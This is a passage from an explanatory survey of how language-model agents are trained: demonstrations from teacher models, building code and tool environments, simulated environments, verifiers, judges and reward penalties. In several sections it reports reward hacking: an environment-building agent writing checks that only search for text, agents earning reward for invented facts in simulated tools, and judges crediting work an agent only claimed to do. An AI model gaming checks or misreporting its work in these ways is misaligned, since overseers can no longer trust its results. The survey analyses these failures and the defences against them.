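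| Training trajectories | Agents' Last Exam | WildClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 21.5 |
| 16,000 | 28.7 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 with up to 20 turns | 13.3 | 22.8 |
| 1,000 with 41 to 60 turns | 17.5 | 27.8 |

Scores rose with each increase in the number of trajectories, from 1,000 to 3,600, 8,000 and then 16,000, with no sign of the plateau that Raoof and colleagues found. This may be because WorkForge grows by adding new tasks rather than more attempts at old ones.

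Trajectory length also mattered. Training on 1,000 long trajectories produced most of the WildClawBench gain from the full 16,000. But the length groups had the same number of trajectories, so the long group probably contained several times as much text, and perhaps harder tasks. The matched-token result of Raoof and colleagues suggests that length has some effect of its own, but because their cut-off was five turns, it provides little evidence about the difference between 20 turns and 60.

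The selection method also had a large effect. When the researchers chose 1,000 trajectories by a program's score, the resulting model scored 14.9 on Agents' Last Exam. Choosing by a judge model's score gave 15.6, and choosing by the average of the two gave 22.1. A program can check exact values and a judge can assess the quality of a document, so each can catch faults that the other misses.

### Moving demonstrations into mid-training

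An average WorkForge trajectory is about 76,000 tokens long, so demonstrations like these only become usable once mid-training begins to extend the context.

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six fully open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Kimi K2. The K2 Team adds agent trajectories as soon as context extension begins. The largest model has 375 billion parameters. Its mid-training covers about 1.9 trillion tokens, and sequences grow from 32,000 to 128,000 and then 512,000 tokens.

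Mid-training can also use much more data than a conventional SFT stage. The K2 Team's collection for mid- and post-training holds 106 million documents and trajectories, with 1.17 trillion tokens. The team built one part from 21 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a repository. A pull request contains the code but rarely the thinking behind it, so the team had a language model write a task description and the developer's reasoning before each edit, leaving the code unchanged. This produced 14.6 million documents that read like coding sessions.

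At this scale, the K2 Team mostly does not check whether the trajectories are correct. It argues that unverified attempts still teach useful behaviour, such as exploring a repository and recovering from errors. It trains on nearly all the trajectories, then repeats the correct ones in the final phase. The Kimi Team discards failures, and the WorkForge experiment suggests that careful selection helps, at least with 1,000 examples.

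These policies are compatible if they suit different stages of training. The ROME team used both: mid-training included about 300 billion tokens of teacher trajectories, some of them corrected failures, and later SFT used stricter filters.

Large collections can also repeat one accidental detail millions of times. The K2 Team had 2.3 million recorded coding trajectories from single pull requests, and in all of them the repository was in a folder called `/workspace`. The model kept looking for that folder when the repository was somewhere else. On tasks that did not name the working directory, it needed twice as many commands and its pass rate fell by 40%. The team then varied the folder and added a step in which the agent checks where it is.

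The clearest measurement of the benefit of agentic mid-training is still Singhal and colleagues' comparison with and without agent trajectories.

### The dispute over copying stronger models

Most of these demonstrations come from models that other developers built. There is a technical dispute about how much a model should learn this way, separate from the question of whether developers had permission to use them.

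The main arguments for training on demonstrations are speed and coverage. A student model can learn a skill from a teacher's examples without discovering it by trial and error. For example, Terminal-Bench's harness keeps the terminal open between commands, so a slow command can appear to hang. After mid-training, the K2 Team's largest model fell into loops of interrupt commands in 12.9% of its attempts. RL on other kinds of task barely lowered this rate, to 11.6%. The team then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that included this harness. In these demonstrations, the teacher waited in 70% of the turns that followed unchanged output. After fine-tuning, the model fell into loops in less than 1% of its attempts.

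Over the same stage, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 46.1% to 70.2%. This shows that demonstrations can quickly supply behaviour that earlier training had missed. It does not show that imitation beats RL, because the RL included no such terminal tasks and the SFT stage covered 330 billion tokens on many subjects.

Microsoft disagrees in its report on the model MAI-Thinking-1, arguing that abilities should be learned rather than inherited from a teacher. There are several technical reasons to support this view. A student that only copies successful trajectories has no examples of tasks that its teacher cannot solve. It also learns from histories the teacher produced but must act on histories it produces itself. If each step has a 1% chance of taking it into a situation unlike those in the demonstrations, it has a 72% chance of completing 32 steps without this happening, but only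 a 37% chance of completing 100. After a mistake the teacher never made, the demonstrations may not show how to recover. RL avoids this mismatch because the model trains on situations that its own actions produced.

Students also pick up habits from their teachers that are unrelated to the task. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two of the K2 Team's teachers, often mentioned a "desired oververbosity" level in their reasoning, though no one had asked for one. The phrase appeared in 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the data. Other teachers called themselves Claude or ChatGPT. The K2 Team now rejects such examples automatically, but this only catches habits that someone has already noticed.

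Models trained on demonstrations pick up some habits that are specific to the teacher's harness. In the WorkForge study, a model trained on 8,000 trajectories from Claude Code scored 24.2 on Agents' Last Exam when tested in Claude Code, compared with 16.1 for a model trained on trajectories from another harness, OpenClaw. On WildClawBench, which the researchers ran in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points. To reduce this dependence, the K2 Team randomises the names, parameters and descriptions of tools in its search and general tool-use data, so that the model has to read each schema.

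None of these results shows how much a developer gives up by avoiding teachers. Measuring that would require training the same base model twice with the same amount of computation, once on a teacher's demonstrations and once on only its own successes. Golubev and colleagues showed that the second approach can work for a model that already solves a tenth of its tasks. It is much less promising for a model that starts at Qwen3-8B's level.

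### Going beyond the teacher

The teacher need not work under the same conditions as the student, which loosens the limit on what the student can copy. The K2 Team uses this in several ways. For example, to create questions about long documents, it shows the teacher only a few short passages and has it write and answer a question about them. The training example then replaces the passages with the full document, up to 512,000 tokens long. The student trains on a correct answer to a problem that the teacher might have failed if it had to find the passages itself.

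The team builds long coding sessions in a similar way. It gives the teacher a series of pull requests from one repository, one at a time. Each request starts a fresh session on the code left by the previous one, with a short summary of the work so far. The team then removes the summaries and joins the sessions into a single conversation of up to 512,000 tokens. The student trains on this whole conversation, though the teacher never had to manage it all at once.

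SFT can pair an action with a different context from the one in which it was taken, as long as the action is still good there. RL cannot, because it adjusts the probabilities of choices the model made in a particular context.

For the hardest coding tasks, the K2 Team adds an advisor, a second model that can read the reference solution and hidden tests but cannot edit the code. When the first model, the solver, is about to submit its work, the advisor either accepts the draft or gives a hint and has the solver rewrite that step. The hint may rely only on facts the solver could already have found, and must not reveal the solution.

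In the `stats.py` example, a hidden test might fail because another file relies on the old division error. The advisor could not reveal this, but it could point out that the solver had run only one test and had not looked for other uses of the function. With suitable models, the hint is written in the first person and begins the solver's next block of reasoning. A student trained on the trajectory therefore learns to raise such doubts without an advisor.

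The solver completed 54.1% of 168,990 tasks on its own. The team ran the failed tasks again with the advisor, which raised the share of tasks with at least one successful trajectory to 73.0%. On one set of terminal tasks, that share rose from 30.5% to 66.9%. Some of this gain would have come from a second attempt without advice, so the figures overstate the advisor's contribution.

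## Building the environments in which models practise

Developers can record demonstrations once and train on them many times, but RL needs a working environment for every new attempt. The environment must supply a starting state, tools that read or change that state, a task, and a way to check the outcome. For the `stats.py` repair, these are a container with the repository before the fix, a terminal and an editor, the request to fix the failing test, and tests that run after the agent finishes.

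Trainers must also be able to restore the starting state, because RL usually samples several attempts at the same task and compares their scores. If one attempt leaves an edited file behind, the next begins with part of the work already done. Most live services offer no reset. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to build substitutes, along with cost, safety and privacy.

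The survey's classification has two main branches. In symbolic synthesis, code defines how the environment responds. Developers can wrap existing data such as GitHub issues, make simplified copies of real systems such as websites, or generate environments almost from scratch. In neural synthesis, a neural network predicts the response as an image, as text or in an internal numerical form. The boundaries within the symbolic branch are loose, and the survey assigns different categories to two systems that both turn GitHub pull requests into tasks. The practical question for a trainer is whether tool calls are answered by real software, by a program that a model wrote for the purpose, or by a language model that makes up a plausible reply.

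### Turning repositories into tasks

A merged pull request records the code before and after a change, so a repository's history contains thousands of problems with known solutions. But it rarely contains a machine setup on which the old code still runs. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) offered 2,438 executable tasks from 11 Python repositories, along with 64,689 issues that had no environment.

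*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process that started with 6 million pull requests from 5,200 repositories and used three agents in sequence to produce 100,000 tasks.

1. The first agent works in a container that holds the repository. It reads the installation files, installs what the code needs and uses the error messages to resolve conflicts. A language model then condenses its commands into a Dockerfile, a recipe from which the container software Docker can rebuild the same setup.
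2. The second agent writes tests, runs them in the container and revises them. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they catch damage to other functions. The median task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 68 pass-to-pass tests.
3. The third agent writes the task description. The pull request's own description is a poor substitute because developers often write it after the fix, and it may give the solution away. The agent also reads the tests, since a test may call a function that does not exist yet and the description then has to specify it.

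For `stats.py`, the fail-to-pass test would call the function with an empty list. A careless fix would fail if a pass-to-pass test happens to exercise the file that relies on the old division error, but would otherwise earn the full reward.

Building a separate environment for each pull request would have taken too many resources, so Zhao and colleagues built at most ten per repository. They ran the tests for each remaining pull request in the environment built for the pull request with the nearest number, and kept the task if the tests worked there. This gave an average of 19 tasks per repository. To check that the tasks were useful, they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 71,498 successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.2. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 22% to 64% according to the paper's abstract, or to 60% according to its introduction.

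Many old repositories no longer install. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of harder repository tasks, lists packages that have disappeared, outdated interfaces and missing system libraries among the causes. It ran each task's tests five times and discarded any task whose results varied, because an unstable test would reward or punish an agent at random. For *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark on making large codebases faster, an automated pipeline produced working build scripts for 1,232 of 3,181 pull requests. This cost $446, or about 36 cents per success. Losing the other 61% was a bigger drawback than the expense, and the losses are unlikely to be random, since software that is hard to install drops out first.

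Agents that specialise in building environments do better than general ones. The agents in *EnvAgent* (November 2026) got an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories running, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code. An earlier test, *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), found that the best combination of model and harness succeeded on 37.7% of tasks from 40 repositories in nine languages. The two tests used different repositories and criteria, so they do not show how much the field improved over the year. *DockSmith* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to write and repair Docker setups, which its developers used to collect more than 30,000 environments from over 15,000 repositories. Building environments is also good practice for other tasks, since adding trajectories from this work to other training data raised scores by up to 3.37 points on tasks such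 as those in Terminal-Bench.

The agent that builds an environment can also take shortcuts. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes checking scripts that only searched the source files for an expected piece of text. Such a script would reject a correct repair of `stats.py` that used different wording, and accept a broken one that contained the right line. The developers added a detector that looks for such scripts while the agent works. They also gave the agent tools to switch the repository between its broken and fixed versions, so it could confirm that its script distinguished them. Repeated checking raised the rate of successful builds on held-out pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

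### Terminals, the web and desktops

Terminal tasks are easy to reset because everything the agent can change is in one container, but finding enough tasks is difficult. Li, Jin and colleagues describe two ways to create more. In CLI-Gym, an agent deliberately breaks a working setup, and the task is to repair it. Endless Terminals generates tasks by combining file operations, network settings and similar elements. It keeps a task only if the container builds and tests can verify both the starting state and the finished one. A saved container stays the same for years, but a task that downloads packages can still fail when those packages change.

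Live search environments take almost no work to build, but developers pay for queries, and services can fail or limit access. The web also changes during training, so two attempts at the same question may get different pages, and a stored answer may go out of date. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), on a 560-billion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes how to write search questions with a single answer. The team links little-known Wikipedia entries into a graph, writes a question about part of it and obscures the names, places, dates and numbers. An agent then searches for other answers that fit. The team keeps the question only if the intended answer is right and every alternative is wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but the correct answer can still change later.

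Browser tasks on live sites have a more serious problem, because the agent's actions have real consequences. A trainer cannot let an agent place thousands of real orders, and a site redesign can break a task overnight. VeriEnv, one alternative in the survey, uses a model to rebuild real websites as private copies. A copy can be reset and does not change when the live site does, but it lacks any behaviour the model failed to reproduce.

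Desktop tasks require a whole operating system in a virtual machine, which takes more memory and starts more slowly than a container. Checking them is also harder, because there are many correct ways to edit a document. OSWorld-MCP, a benchmark that combines screen control with tool calls, used automatic checks and expert review. Freezing the software versions keeps tasks stable, but the agent then practises on menus and buttons that users may no longer have.

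### Environments written as programs

Developers cannot download the internal systems of an airline or a bank, but a model can write small replacements, like the ROME team's imitations of billing systems. Their code can enforce rules such as "a customer cannot return an item twice". The trainer resets the environment by reloading the database that holds its state.

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,978 such environments with 19,822 different tools. They took the themes from descriptions of real MCP servers, from tool documentation and from the product requirement documents that companies write to specify new software. A theme might be an online shop, for example.

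An agent with a search engine and a browser collects real product data from the web and organises it into a database. It repeats this several times because a single pass usually produced a small, simple database. A coding agent then writes the tools, such as `find_product`, `create_order` and `get_order_details`, along with unit tests for each. Dong and colleagues keep a tool if its code compiles and it passes more than half of its tests. This is a weak requirement, since a tool that fails four out of ten tests is still kept.

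One way to create a task is to connect the tools in a graph. An edge has a weight of 3 if one tool needs another's output, as `get_order_details` needs the order number from `create_order`. It has a weight of 2 if the output is useful but available elsewhere, and 1 if the tools are independent. A random walk that favours heavier edges then picks a sequence of tools. If the probabilities are proportional to the weights, a walk that can follow edges of weights 3, 2 and 1 takes them with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

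The system fills in the arguments and runs the sequence of tool calls to get the correct answer. A language model writes a request that this sequence would satisfy, without naming any tools, so the agent in training gets a customer's goal and has to work out the steps. A second method produces tasks with loops and conditions. A model writes the request, a Python program that solves it, and another program that checks the answer or the final database.

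As a last check, an agent attempts each task five times, and the task survives if at least two attempts succeed. If the agent's success rate is $p$ and its attempts are independent, the chance of survival is

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4.$$

A task's chance of passing the filter is 81% if the agent solves it half the time, but 8% if the agent solves it a tenth of the time. So the filter removes many hard but valid tasks along with the impossible ones. Yet a stronger model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, solved most of the finished tasks only once in ten attempts when Dong and colleagues tested it. These findings are hard to reconcile, but one possible explanation is that the researchers made the task descriptions vaguer after the check.

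They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B first on 40,000 demonstrations from a Doubao model, then with RL on 5,000 of the new tasks. They tested both models on three benchmarks built by others: MCP-Mark, which uses services such as GitHub and Notion; the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a broad test of tool calls; and τ²-bench.

| Model | MCP-Mark | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench, mean of three domains |
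|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 40.4 | 26.2 |
| Agent-World-8B | 8.9 | 51.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.4 | 41.0 | 32.4 |
| Agent-World-14B | 13.3 | 55.8 | 60.9 |

The paper reports τ²-bench averages of 61.8 and 65.4 for its own models, which are higher than the plain mean of the domain scores printed beside them. The table uses the plain mean, which matches the paper's averages for the two Qwen3 models. The gain is large with either average.

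Skills improved most where the benchmark resembled the training environments. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 9.5% to 38.1% on MCP-Mark's database tasks but stayed at 4.4% on the GitHub tasks.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of environments. The average score over four parts of the benchmarks rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with nearly 2,000, and most of the increase came before 500. The score for zero environments is that of the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the increase may come from the demonstrations rather than the variety of environments.

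Finally, they had an agent examine the trained model's failures on new tasks and identify weak areas, and the system then generated more tasks for those areas. After two rounds, the larger model's score on MCP-Mark's database tasks had risen from 29.5% to 38.1%. The reported comparison did not include a model given the same extra training on ordinary tasks, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the diagnosis.

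*AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) describes a larger collection, with 5,018 environments, 255,375 tools and 52,361 tasks. Each environment has about 51 tools on average, some with similar names but different functions, so an agent has to read their descriptions. For planning problems, such as finding the best schedule under many constraints, the team uses a conventional solver to guide how tasks are built or to compute the answer, so the collection can include tasks that no available language model solves reliably. Training on this collection raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on four benchmarks, including one of the team's own, from 22.9% to 41.7%.

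Environments written entirely by a model tend to be too tidy. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (WorkForge) compares pairs of office workspaces built from the same specification, one with files from the web and one with files generated by a model. The workspaces built from web files had 5.4 times as many files and 2.4 times as many file types. An agent has to search them for the relevant evidence, whereas in model-written workspaces the evidence tends to be in a few obvious places. This supports Agent-World's use of web data, although a model does not necessarily learn more in a larger workspace.

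### Keeping a large environment consistent

Adding tools makes an environment harder, but it can also make the rewards wrong. Suppose a developer adds a refund tool to the shop. A refund requires a payment record, but the database has only orders. An agent that correctly calls the tool gets an error and fails the task, so RL makes the correct behaviour less likely.

The LongCat Team designed its construction method to avoid such false failures. For each of more than 20 domains, a model designs a set of over 60 tools and the matching database tables, and writes the code. Unit tests and a debugging agent check the result, and over 95% of the designs end up as working tools. The team then samples a short chain of tools that can solve some task, and creates all the database records that the chain needs. It expands the environment one tool at a time, adding a tool only if the existing tools and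 records already meet all its requirements. For example, it could add the refund tool only after the payment tool and its records were in place.

If enough unused tools remain, the method may start a second chain and expand that too. The likelihood depends on how complex the environment already is and how hard it is for a strong model to find another valid chain. Every finished environment has at least 20 tools. The larger environments often allow several solutions, so the team also checks that the scoring criteria accept any valid chain, not just the original one.

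This produced over 10,000 environments. During RL on these synthetic environments alone, the model's scores also rose on several outside benchmarks, which suggests that the skills were not specific to the invented tools.

### Environments imitated by a language model

A language model can also simulate the environment by writing what each tool might return, as the Kimi Team's simulator did to produce demonstrations. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to RL and used a free model, Qwen3-8B, for every part of the environment.

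The TRUSTEE method needs only a list of tool names, descriptions and parameters. Qwen3-8B generates a task for a few of these tools, including a user with a goal and a first message. It then simulates the user and the result of every tool call, so no tool runs. Finally, it scores the attempt as 1, 0 or −1. In each of 200 training steps, the agent made eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

These are the percentages of test problems solved before and after training:

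| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn, curated | 8.4 → 83.9 | 87.8 → 89.0 | 87.8 → 89.7 |
| BFCL, single-turn, from users | 4.7 → 72.5 | 82.2 → 81.4 | 80.3 → 82.2 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 0.0 → 7.9 | 32.1 → 35.6 | 39.9 → 46.4 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 26.0 → 32.0 | 22.0 → 22.0 | 24.0 → 26.0 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4.4 → 5.3 | 27.2 → 28.1 | 43.0 → 45.6 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 1.8 → 6.1 | 9.7 → 16.7 | 15.8 → 17.5 |

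Qwen3-8B-Base had received only pre-training, so its large single-turn gains probably come mostly from learning to write valid calls. It still solved few multi-turn tasks. The most interesting result is the 6.5-point multi-turn gain of Qwen3-8B, which practised in an environment run by a copy of itself. With 800 test problems, chance alone would rarely produce a gain that large. Qwen3-8B's three gains on τ²-bench amount to one, three and two extra tasks, too few to be strong evidence of improvement.

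According to Tang and colleagues, a model can improve by practising against itself because the simulator has information that the agent lacks. The simulator has the user's actual goal and the list of tools the agent is expected to use, while the agent has to find these out. Hiding the goal from the simulator lowered the multi-turn score from 46.4% to 43.0%.

Tang and colleagues also argue that the simulator does not have to be accurate. An agent that asks for the weather in Seattle can learn to choose the right tool and pass the right date even if the forecast is fictional. They cite ZeroSearch, an earlier project in which agents learned about as well from a 7-billion-parameter model imitating a search engine as from real search. Simulation is also quick to set up. Training Qwen3-8B took 30 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 170 hours for EnvScaler, a method that uses program-written environments,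 and the multi-turn scores were close (46.4% and 44.5%).

This argument is weaker for tools that change something. When an agent books the last seat on a flight, a database reduces the number of free seats to zero, and every later call reflects that. A simulator, whose only record is the conversation, may offer the same seat again or report success for an order number that the agent made up. In the second case, the agent may earn a reward for inventing facts. Li, Jin and colleagues name hallucination, inconsistency and drift over long interactions as the main weaknesses of environments simulated in text.

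The risk of such an error grows with every step, as it does when a student model strays from its teacher's demonstrations. TRUSTEE limits the risk by keeping tasks short, with one to three expected tool calls and at most six agent turns. Raising the limit to ten turns lowered the multi-turn score to 44.3%, which Tang and colleagues attribute partly to the simulator becoming unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge, gave 100 simulated conversations with state-changing tools high marks for consistency, but the researchers did not train an agent on them.

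A larger simulator does not reliably help. Replacing the Qwen3-8B simulator with a compressed version of Qwen3.5-397B raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's multi-turn score by 2.3 points but lowered the Qwen3-8B agent's score by 5.1.

Some researchers train the simulator on real records instead. SWE-World, which *daVinci-Env* (2026) mentions in a review of coding environments, replaces Docker with a model trained on past interactions between agents and software. This saves the work of maintaining containers, but the simulator may wrongly indicate that code works. The Kimi Team used real sandboxes for programming tasks because of this risk.

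### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A task that the model always solves is as useless for RL as one that it always fails, because all the attempts get the same score. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

If a model solves a task half the time, eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance falls to 34% when the model's success rate is 5% or 95%, and to 8% when it is 1% or 99%.

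Developers therefore measure the model's success rate on each task before training and remove tasks where the rate is very low or very high. As the model improves, however, tasks that were too hard become useful and others become too easy. The LongCat Team starts with easier tasks and tasks that teach basic skills, such as choosing a tool, and later moves to harder tasks that combine these skills. It also has the model make more attempts at tasks with low success rates, which increases the chance of at least one success.

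In a simulated environment, the trainer can change the difficulty directly. TRUSTEE uses a scale from 1 to 100 that controls the number of tools and turns, how much guidance the agent gets, how vague the user is and how strict the scoring is. The level rises by 3 when the average reward in a training step is above 0.5 and falls by 3 when it is below 0. Qwen3-8B reached 46.4% on the multi-turn test with this rule and 41.5% when every setting stayed at its hardest level. But it reached only 27.4% when just the tool settings were fixed at their hardest level. This inconsistency suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, so the rule's 4.9-point benefit is uncertain.

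Discarding every task that the model fails would also remove the tasks from which it could learn the most. AgentOmnia keeps these tasks by starting the agent partway through a known solution. For example, if every attempt at a 20-step task fails, the trainer can replay the first 15 steps and let the agent do the last five. The agent starts later if that is still too hard, and earlier as it improves, until it does the whole task.

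### Training with unreliable tools

Environments built in these ways usually lack the problems of real use, where tools time out or return partial results and users leave out details or change how they ask. An agent whose tool calls never fail in training may not learn to retry them or to look for the information elsewhere.

The LongCat Team added two kinds of noise to its environments. Instruction noise makes the user's requests more ambiguous and varied, and tool noise produces failed calls, inconsistent responses and incomplete results. The task has to remain solvable, because otherwise the model would be penalised for correct behaviour, as it would be with an inconsistent database. The team starts training with mild noise and adds more when the model does nearly as well with noise as without it.

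The team compared the model before RL with versions trained with and without noise. It used τ²-bench and VitaBench, a benchmark of everyday services such as food delivery and travel, each in a normal and a noisy version. The scores are averages of four runs:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL without noise | RL with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
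| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

RL in environments without noise added 8.3 points on the normal version of τ²-bench but only 3.4 on the noisy one. Training with noise added another 4.9 points on noisy τ²-bench and 7.2 on noisy VitaBench, without lowering scores on the normal versions. The resulting model still scored 21 points lower on noisy τ²-bench than on the normal version. If the noise in the tests resembles the noise in training, the benefit could be smaller with tools that fail in other ways.

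## Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A verifier has to score an attempt before the model can learn from it through RL. RL then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that the verifier scored highly by mistake.

Verifiers differ in how easily a person can check their results. Anyone can rerun a unit test and see the result. Developers use a language model to judge questions that no test can settle, such as whether a market report is well argued, and sometimes the judge is the same model they are training.

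### Tests, final states and known answers

For a software task, the usual score is 1 if the finished repository passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Scoring by the share of tests passed would reward partial progress, but most of the tests only check that working functions still work. With the median numbers in Zhao and colleagues' collection, 2 failing tests and 68 passing ones, an agent that changed nothing would receive 97% of the reward.

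Partial credit is safer when the agent has to write the whole program. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a graded score for kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel that fails to compile gets a fixed penalty, and one that produces wrong outputs gets a penalty based on its pass rate. Only a kernel that passes every test can earn a bonus for speed. The bonus depends on the logarithm of the speed-up, so going from 8 to 16 times as fast is worth no more than going from 1 to 2 times. It is capped at a 16-fold speed-up, which keeps a few extreme measurements from dominating training.

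Tests can miss faults, such as damage to another file in the `stats.py` example. They can also reject a correct repair, for instance if they require a particular error message that isn't in the task description.

When an agent acts on a database, the verifier can inspect the final records. *K2-Horizon* describes training a separate expert model with RL for each of several domains. The tool-use expert's reward combines programmed checks of the final database with other checks by a judging model, which gives a graded score.

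A state check can be too strict or too loose. Comparing the whole database with one expected copy would penalise an agent for wording a note differently. Checking only the relevant order would miss an agent that cancelled a second order by mistake. The database also does not show what the agent told the customer. If the rules forbid a refund, an agent that explains this leaves the same records as one that promises a refund and never issues it.

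For search questions, the verifier compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. The K2 Team uses a judging model for this comparison because a correct answer can take many forms. Only the answer counts towards the score, so a lucky guess gets as much credit as careful research. In maths and science training, the team excludes an attempt from the update if the judge refuses to score it, so the refusal doesn't penalise the model being trained.

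To discourage guessing, the K2 Team also rewards abstention. On a question with a known answer, a correct response scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.25. If the model can tell that a question is answerable, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when its chance of being right is above 25%. But on half of these training questions the right response is to abstain, which scores 1. A model that always abstained would average 0.625, while one that never abstained would average at most 0.5. To do better than constant abstention, the model has to learn which questions it can answer.

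### Rubrics and judging models

Rubrics can supply rewards as well as filter demonstrations. A judge model receives the request, the agent's output and the criteria. In part of *K2-Horizon*'s instruction-following training, the reward is the share of criteria on which the judge reaches the expected verdict. The knowledge-work expert produces files such as documents and spreadsheets, and a judge scores them on a graded scale against each task's criteria.

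People can check a judge's verdict on each criterion, but not for every attempt in a large training run. A judge may also give credit for work the agent only claimed to have done, such as verifying the figures in a report.

*Kimi K2* describes two defences against this. For instructions with several constraints, code checks measurable ones such as length, and a judging model assesses the rest. An additional check looks for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. The Kimi Team trained a separate judge to find sentences with factual claims that the context does not support. Combining different kinds of check can help. In the WorkForge experiment, a program and a judge together selected better training data than either did alone.

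### When the model judges its own work

For creative writing and open-ended questions, the Kimi Team uses a "self-critique rubric reward". Kimi K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as the critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs. The critic uses core rubrics that describe the assistant's general values, prescriptive rubrics intended to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of instruction. It can vary the weight it gives most of these criteria, though the team can make some mandatory. The model first learned to judge responses from preference data during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

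*DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar arrangement for tasks that are hard to verify. Developers have traditionally scored attempts at such tasks with a reward model like WebGPT's, trained on many human judgements. DeepSeek replaced it with a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates a trajectory using a rubric. The model being trained also serves as the judge, and RL improves its judging along with its other skills.

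Having a model judge its own work risks being circular. A model that has learned a wrong date may put it in a report and then mark the report correct. RL can also amplify small biases in the judge. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to confident language, the model can raise its score by sounding more confident, which is easier than being right more often. A separate judge can have the same biases, but its standards stay fixed unless someone retrains it. When the judge is also in training, its standards can shift along with the behaviour it scores.

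Kimi K2's use of rankings protects against a critic that becomes more lenient towards every response, since the order stays the same, but not against one that is biased towards a particular style. The Kimi Team addresses this mainly by continually updating the critic with attempts at tasks that have verifiable answers. For instance, if one solution to a maths problem is right and another is wrong, the critic can learn to prefer the right one. The team argues that this also improves the critic's judgement on tasks without verifiable answers.

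DeepSeek replies that the judge can use the model's full reasoning ability, which makes its scores more robust, and that a small, varied set of human annotations is then enough. It does not explain what determines the reward for a good judgement, though this probably comes from the annotations.

Both replies depend on the judging skill transferring. This is plausible where the tasks overlap, since a model that gets better at finding errors in a proof may also find more errors in a technical report. It is less plausible for taste or tact, because a maths problem provides no evidence about which response is more tasteful or tactful. A direct test would compare the critic's rankings with people's at several points during training, using only tasks without checkable answers. Neither team reports such a test, so the case for self-judging rests mainly on the design.

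### Penalties for bad calls and long attempts

Developers often add shaping terms to the main score, which reward or penalise how the agent works. *K2-Horizon* lists these penalties for tool calls:

| Expert | Penalties | Attempts penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | −0.3 / −0.05 | All |
| Tool use | −0.3 / −0.1 | Correct ones only |
| Search | −0.3 / −0.1 | Correct ones only |
| Reasoning | None listed | |
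| Instruction following | None listed | |

Presumably, the larger penalty is for invalid calls (those the harness cannot parse or that name a nonexistent tool) and the smaller one is for repeated calls. If so, a correct search attempt with an invalid call would score 0.7 instead of 1.

These penalties nearly eliminated invalid calls by the knowledge-work expert. The share of its attempts containing an invalid call fell from 32.2% at the start of RL to 0.1% by the end, with most of the improvement in the first 30 training steps. Its score including penalties rose 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, but its task score excluding them rose only 11 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the apparent gain therefore came from avoiding penalties. The tool-use expert made just 81 malformed calls out of 4.74 million, so it had almost nothing to learn about avoiding them.

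Penalties for repetition can also penalize good work. The `stats.py` repair runs the same test command twice, and the second run confirms the fix. A rule that counts identical commands would have to account for the edit between the two runs.

Length budgets limit how much text the model can use. When training Kimi K2, the Kimi Team set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, then cut off and penalised longer responses. DeepSeek used different length penalties and context limits to train separate modes for quick and extended reasoning.

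Moonshot AI continued this approach in its next major model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026). According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article about that report, each problem has a token budget, and an attempt that exceeds it receives a reward of −1. Training starts with the largest budget, which Moonshot then lowers to produce models that use less reasoning. If a wrong answer scores 0, a model close to its limit does better to guess than to keep working and risk the penalty.

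How unfinished attempts are scored can determine whether training appears to work. *K2-Horizon*'s search expert had a limit of 96,000 tokens, and the share of attempts cut off at that limit rose from 14.3% to 22.4% during RL. The expert's average score rose from 55.4% to 61.8% with these attempts excluded, but only from 47.6% to 47.9% with them counted as failures.

### Rewards for individual steps

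An outcome score gives useful and useless steps the same credit. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, tried to reward steps separately.

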